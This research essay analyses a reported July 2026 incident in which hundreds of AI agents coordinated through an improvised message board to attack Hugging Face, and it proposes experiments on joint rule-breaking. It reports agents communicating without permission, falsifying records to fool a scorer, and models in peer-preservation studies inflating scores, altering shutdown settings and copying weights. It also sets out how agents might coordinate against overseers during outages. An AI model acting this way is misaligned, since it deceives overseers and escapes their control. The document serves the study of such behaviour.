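In the July incident, OpenAI's staff underestimated what they saw, but they faced no overwhelming emergency like the one in Christiano's scenario. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

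The agents are not known to have received any order to stop during the attack. Most of the agents on the board stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Nobody knows whether they would have obeyed a person who told them to stop.

The incident also provides no evidence of the kind of long-hidden preference that Kuran describes. The agents wrote their plans openly in their chains of thought, and when they tried to falsify records of their actions, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents had been communicating without permission since May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this that month, but the people responsible for responding did not recognise its importance.

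Most agents were also still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set, so they were cheating at their assignment more than abandoning it. Some moved away from it, and one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. A hidden preference remains possible because the investigators could not test the main model or study its training, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have missed subtle deception.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and OpenAI uses the same term. The attack is a warning about a different danger from the one Christiano describes, because hundreds of agents broke their instructions together without a crisis or, as far as anyone can tell, a hidden goal.

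### Whether conformity experiments would have predicted it

Someone who knew only the results of conformity experiments would have expected the agents to influence one another through their messages, and might have expected a sudden switch, but would probably have guessed that far fewer agents would join than did. At the 17.4 per cent that Soffer and colleagues measured for AI majorities, about 93 of the 533 agents would have joined. At least 480 did.

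The comparison is not quite fair to the experiments, because the tested models gave up answers they already had right, while many agents in July had no legitimate solution to give up and their peers were offering something useful. Since the harder picture tasks produced more conformity, a forecaster could have guessed that impossible tasks would make agents easier to lead, but could not have calculated from the experiments how much higher the conformity rate should be.

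The conformity experiments also gave little reason to expect that agents would look for one another, set up a communication channel, divide up the work or risk their own results. OpenAI's training records would have been a better guide, because they showed that agents tried to get round restrictions when they could not complete a task, and that unauthorised communication became more common over a training run.

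One incident cannot show whether models with high conformity rates are more likely to act together like this. Researchers would first need the conformity rates of the models involved, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model and closed it to researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

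## What evidence would tell us more

Nobody can tell from the logs of the July 2026 attack how much each of three factors contributed: the agents' shared weights, the news that the attack worked, and the sight of others joining. An experiment could vary each factor separately. The design below is a proposal, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Ten warehouses and a forbidden override

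Ten agents each run a simulated warehouse for a simulated week. Their standing goal is to ship as many orders as possible. They have tools to move stock, read a shared log, check the overseer's current instructions and send commands. The overseer has capped the speed of the conveyor belts and forbidden the agents to lift the cap. If at least six agents send an override command in the same hour, the software will lift the cap, but only in the warehouses of the agents that sent one.

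If the override works, each warehouse that took part ships 40 more orders, so G, the gain from success, is 40. If fewer than six agents send the command, the system temporarily locks their warehouses and each ships L fewer orders. An agent that stays out neither gains nor loses orders.

In the main part of the experiment, only one of the ten agents is under test, and the experimenters control the other nine. The tested agent needs five of them to join. Before the forbidden override comes up, the group goes through several permitted joint actions, such as sharing a lorry. Agents that sign up for these in the log take part nine times out of ten, and agents that don't sign up never do. This gives the tested agent some basis for predicting what its peers will do.

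| What the experimenters vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| lines in the log reading "Send the override at 14:00" | 1, 5 or 9 |
| signatures on those lines | a different peer for each line, or none |
| L, the tested agent's loss if the override fails | 10 or 160 orders |
| what the peers learn about the tested agent's choice | everything or nothing |

The unsigned lines are the speaker-free control. With the other settings, they make 24 combinations.

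With five signed lines, all five peers must keep their word, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With one signed line, success is almost impossible, and with nine it is almost certain. In the payoff model, the cut-off for p is 10/50 = 0.2 when the loss L is 10 and 160/200 = 0.8 when L is 160. A strategic agent that sees five signed lines should therefore join at the smaller loss and comply at the larger one. With one line it should comply at either loss, and with nine it should join at either.

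To keep the factors independent, a lottery sets the penalty L, and the prompt states that the other agents' losses stay the same. If the overseer appeared to choose L, agents might treat it as a clue to the overseer's strength, and p would change along with L. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) analyses a policymaker who can intervene to make an attack less appealing. It finds that when potential attackers have imprecise information, the signal this sends helps a strong policymaker but harms a weak one.

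All ten agents choose at the same moment, and the public version reveals names only afterwards, so seeing one agent's choice can't affect what the others do. The overseer sees the same information in both versions. The agents can confirm that the order still stands, so none should join in the belief that the overseer has withdrawn it.

The experimenters also need a version in which one command is enough to lift the cap. In the Stag Hunt that Liu and colleagues used, everyone choosing hare stops being an equilibrium when only one player has to choose stag, because any player can do better by switching alone. If an agent lifts the cap as often when it can act alone as when it needs its peers, it is willing to break the rule, but its peers have little influence on that.

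Five models, 40 scenarios and two runs of each would give 400 runs per combination and 9,600 in total. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two combinations would be at most about 7 percentage points. Runs of the same scenario will resemble each other, so the true margin would be wider, and adding scenarios would narrow it more than adding runs. Some scenarios should differ only in wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a voting game in which survival depends on how many agents choose each option. One description emphasises individual survival and the other collective survival. The rules are logically equivalent, so a strategic agent should choose the same way under both.

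### Groups without scripted peers

The main part can't detect a shared cause very well, because only one agent in each group is free to choose. In a further part, all ten agents make their own choices and write their own messages. Some groups are ten copies of one model, and others are five copies each of two models. Half the groups of each type have the shared log, and the rest have no way to communicate. The experimenters run at least 20 groups of each type from the same starting point, because one group isn't enough to tell whether its outcome was likely.

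The following table gives the predictions for agents that act for one reason only.

| Change | Deference | Normative conformity | Shared cause | Strategic coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more signed lines | more join | more join, mainly in public | no change | more join |
| no signatures | agents may still follow the text | agents stop following | no change | agents mostly stop following |
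| a larger L | no change | no change | no change, or a similar drop at 1, 5 and 9 lines | a drop mainly at 5 lines |
| choice hidden from peers | no change | fewer join | no change | no change |
| no log in live groups | joining mostly stops | joining mostly stops | no change | joining stops unless agents can predict each other |
| two models in one live group | their rates converge | their rates converge | each keeps its own rate | their rates converge if each can predict the other |

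Suppose 5 per cent of tested agents join after one signed line, 70 per cent after five and 95 per cent after nine when the loss, L, is 10. When L is 160, the figures are 5, 20 and 90 per cent. The larger loss has then reduced joining by 0, 50 and 5 percentage points, which is close to what strategic coordination predicts. Agents that simply avoid penalties would show a similar drop in all three cases, at least where enough of them joined for a drop to be possible.

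If agents responded to L while the messages stayed the same, that would count against pure deference. Normative conformity would be a poor explanation if agents joined just as often when their peers could not see the choice. But the students Deutsch and Gerard put into competing groups felt an obligation even behind partitions, so hiding the choice may not remove normative pressure. A shared cause could not explain the results if groups of identical copies started alike and ended very differently, or if agents stopped joining when the log was removed. Strategic coordination could not explain them if nine unsigned lines had as much effect as nine signed ones, or if the size of the loss never mattered.

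None of these results would rule out a mixture of peer influence and strategic planning. OpenAI's agents appear to have taken goals from their peers and then planned strategically, so the experiment should estimate how much each factor contributes, not just which one matters more. An agent that recognises that it is being tested may also comply for that reason alone.

### Coordination games without communication

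Agents that want to defy an overseer may be unable to discuss it safely, so it matters whether they can predict one another's choices without messages. Researchers have studied this in much simpler settings. In one game, two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random guesses would match only 1% of the time, but people succeed fairly often because they choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points.

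Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One instruction told the models simply to pick an answer, another to guess what someone else would pick, and a third to try to match the other player. They asked each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options. They measured matching with

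coordination index = sum over all options of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ the number who choose option j. This is the probability that two randomly selected players match. If seven of ten players choose one of four options and the other three each choose a different one, the index is 42/90, or 0.47. Multiplying it by the number of options gives 1.87, compared with about 1 for random choices.

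When told only to pick, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to guess or to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, so people gained more from trying to match. This comparison is useful for studying defection because it helps separate two reasons models might act alike. When models match without trying, the cause is something they share, such as similar training. Only the increase in matching from picking to coordinating is evidence that they anticipate one another.

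More reasoning did not help the models match each other's answers. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often produced elaborate arguments and then chose arbitrarily, such as by picking the first option in a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family matched substantially more often because their answers were less varied. Identical agents might therefore act together without messages even if they are bad at predicting each other.

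In another game, two players with partly conflicting interests divided up disks on a board without talking. If both assigned a disk to the same player, that player received its value. Otherwise, both lost 20 per cent of it. Aharon and colleagues paired models with the recorded choices of students. With the basic prompt, GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 points on average and the human side earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned the same as the larger model, but the human side earned only 18.8. The larger model was better at avoiding disputes but gained little from this.

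These games have no rule to break and no overseer, and most vary the risk only slightly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two versions of the Stag Hunt. In the standard one, stag yields 4 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise, while hare yields 3 against stag and 2 against hare. If p is the probability that the other player chooses stag, stag is the better choice when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or when p is above 2/3. In the riskier version, the payoffs are 5, 0, 4 and 3, and the cut-off is 3/4. A strategic player would respond to the change only if its estimate of p fell between 67 and 75 per cent. The warehouse experiment uses cut-offs of 20 and 80 per cent for this reason.

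Financial games could offer more realistic stakes. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) has language models play depositors in a bank run, creditors deciding whether to renew a loan, and backers of a crowdfunding project. Before each decision, a prompt describes the agent's position and the state of the game after the previous round. An agent's best choice depends heavily on what it expects the others to do, as it would in a joint defection. But a depositor who withdraws money is exercising a right, so these games cannot show how a model responds to an order.

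### Models that protect other models from shutdown

In experiments by Yujin Potter and colleagues, models did break instructions for the sake of another model. Each model received a routine task, such as grading another AI system's work or clearing files from a server. Doing the task properly would have led to the other system's shutdown. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research centre behind the work, reports that all seven frontier models tested sometimes protected the other system, at rates of up to 99 per cent in some conditions. Without being told to protect it, they inflated its scores, changed the shutdown settings or copied its weights to another server. The researchers call this behaviour peer-preservation, without claiming that the models have genuine intentions.

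*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The model read records of how well it had worked with the other system, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. As in the original experiments, the models mostly protected trusted peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up, they also got different results, possibly because Google had altered the model.

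The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, there was no significant difference between protecting the AI system and protecting the person. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but it is not very strong, because a single comparison with 50 runs on each side could miss a difference of almost 20 points.

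Peer-preservation differs from conformity because the other system does not say or do anything for the model to follow. The behaviour also seems deliberate. According to labels from GPT-4.1-mini, 99 per cent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, misbehaved contained written reasoning that both acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 do so less often.

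However, each model acts alone, and its success does not depend on anyone else. The experiments therefore show a possible motive for joint defection but do not test whether models coordinate. Researchers could test this by storing parts of the threatened system on five servers, each controlled by a different agent, so that the system survives only if at least three agents refuse to delete their part. They should also run a version with irreplaceable medical records in place of the AI system. If a model saves the records as often as it saves the AI system, it may just be cautious about permanent deletion.

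### Models trained to have a hidden goal

In the warehouse experiment, the goal of shipping orders comes from the prompt. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests whether agents working on a task comply with a request to shut down, has the same limitation. The paper notes that its results do not show how agents would behave if they pursued misaligned goals acquired in training, and that such agents may resist more. It recommends repeating the tests on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned. It also points out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

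For the warehouse experiment, one team could train some copies of a model to value shipping orders above following the overseer's rules, and give other copies the same amount of neutral training. A second team, which does not know which copies are which, would then run all the conditions. The first team knows which copies have the hidden goal, so it could count how many of each kind join. Those counts could replace the invented figures in the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation, at least for this kind of goal.

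The training must not contain examples of agents defecting together, or the models may just repeat what they learned. Testing mixed groups would also be informative. If three copies with the hidden goal can persuade seven ordinary copies to send the override, a joint defection could happen even if most participants had no hidden goal.

This method cannot show whether a goal that researchers put in deliberately behaves like one that develops by accident. The deliberate goal might be easier to trigger or disappear with less retraining. Researchers can also train only the goals they think of.

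### Looking for expectations inside the model

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether an agent expects others to join, as Liu and colleagues caution about their Stag Hunt. Researchers could instead look for that expectation in the model's activations.

Researchers would first need to distinguish a model's internal representation of whether enough peers will join from a count of their messages. The same nine signed lines make success almost certain if the peers keep their word nine times in ten, but almost impossible, with a probability of about 0.001, if they keep it only once in ten. They could train a simple classifier on the model's activations, using only permitted joint actions, to predict whether enough peers will join. If the classifier also worked on new scenarios and reliability records, it would probably be detecting more than repetition.

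A classifier may still pick up information that the model never uses in its decision. The researchers would therefore also have to alter the activations in the direction that corresponds to "enough will join" and see whether the agent sends the override. A change of the same size in a random direction would serve as a control. If the expectation that enough will join drives the agent's choice, altering that expectation should have the most effect when the agent has seen five signed lines, because that is when it is least sure of success.

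*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* took an early step in this direction by analyzing Llama-3.1-70B's activations. But it did not look for expectations about how others would act, and it did not alter the activations to see whether the vote changed. Doing either requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers would need an open model or a company's cooperation.

### Replaying incidents with one change

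In a replay, investigators take the record of a real incident up to the moment before an agent joined, change part of it, and run the same model from that point many times. For the July attack, one replay could remove the post showing that the attack worked, another the messages showing that others were joining, and a third both. Suppose 90 per cent of the agents join with the full record, 85 per cent without the messages, and 30 per cent without the post. Seeing that the attack worked would then have mattered much more than seeing others join. Investigators could also insert an order to stop, which the agents are not known to have received.

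METR has proposed investigations that would make such replays possible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The researchers would also interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, which could separate a tendency acquired in training from the influence of messages during the incident. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

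The largest obstacle to learning more about what happened in July is that investigators could not run the main model. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter called for investigators to have the sort of access that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, and for legislation to require it after severe incidents.

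The records are also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, although only on a small scale. The researchers also had to reconstruct the times of many messages, so it may be unclear what an agent had read before it acted.

A replay is most reliable for an agent's next decision. Once the agent does something it didn't do in the original run, the investigator has to simulate how the other agents and the attacked servers would have responded. The replayed model may also notice that the situation is not real.

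### Predictions made before a crisis

No experiment or replay can create the conditions of a real crisis, in which overseers are overwhelmed across many organisations at once. But researchers can use their theories to make predictions about smaller disruptions, and check those predictions before a larger one happens.

A useful prediction would name the model, the number of agents, what they can see of one another and how quickly their overseer can respond. It would then give the probability that, say, most of the group will keep breaking a rule after the overseer has confirmed it. An independent body would store the prediction before the event. Researchers could score it with the Brier score,

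(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a theory based on deference gives a probability of 0.2 and one based on strategic coordination gives 0.7. In ten comparable incidents, the agents stop nine times and continue once. The average scores are 0.10 for deference and 0.45 for strategic coordination, so the deference theory has predicted better.

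Such incidents may be common enough to learn from. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Many may have involved only one agent. Companies could add planned exercises, such as ordering a whole group of agents to stop during routine maintenance. They would also have to report the cases in which nothing happened, because otherwise the evidence would seem to support every theory that predicts trouble.

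Predictions have to be made before the event, because explaining it afterwards is much easier. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) used language models as depositors to simulate the American bank failures of March 2023. The simulated depositors withdrew 40 per cent of the money from First Republic, which failed, and 6 per cent from a regional bank, which survived. For Silicon Valley Bank, one standard theory of bank runs implied withdrawals of either 24 or 100 per cent, and another implied more than 99 per cent. The paper reports that its simulation matched the observed partial runs better than either theory. But the researchers already knew what had happened, and the models may have read about it in training, so predicting the next bank run would be a harder test.

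Researchers could also test whether agents break rules together more often as disruptions get worse. If they do so more often when overseers take hours to respond than when they take minutes, that would be a reason to expect more trouble in a crisis lasting days. This extrapolation could fail if strategic agents behaved well until they had a real chance of success. Years of accurate predictions about minor incidents would be consistent both with agents that will never defect and with agents that are waiting. The predictions might still expose agents that misjudge their chances, such as a group that follows a rule for months and breaks it only during outages, when its overseers can't see the logs.
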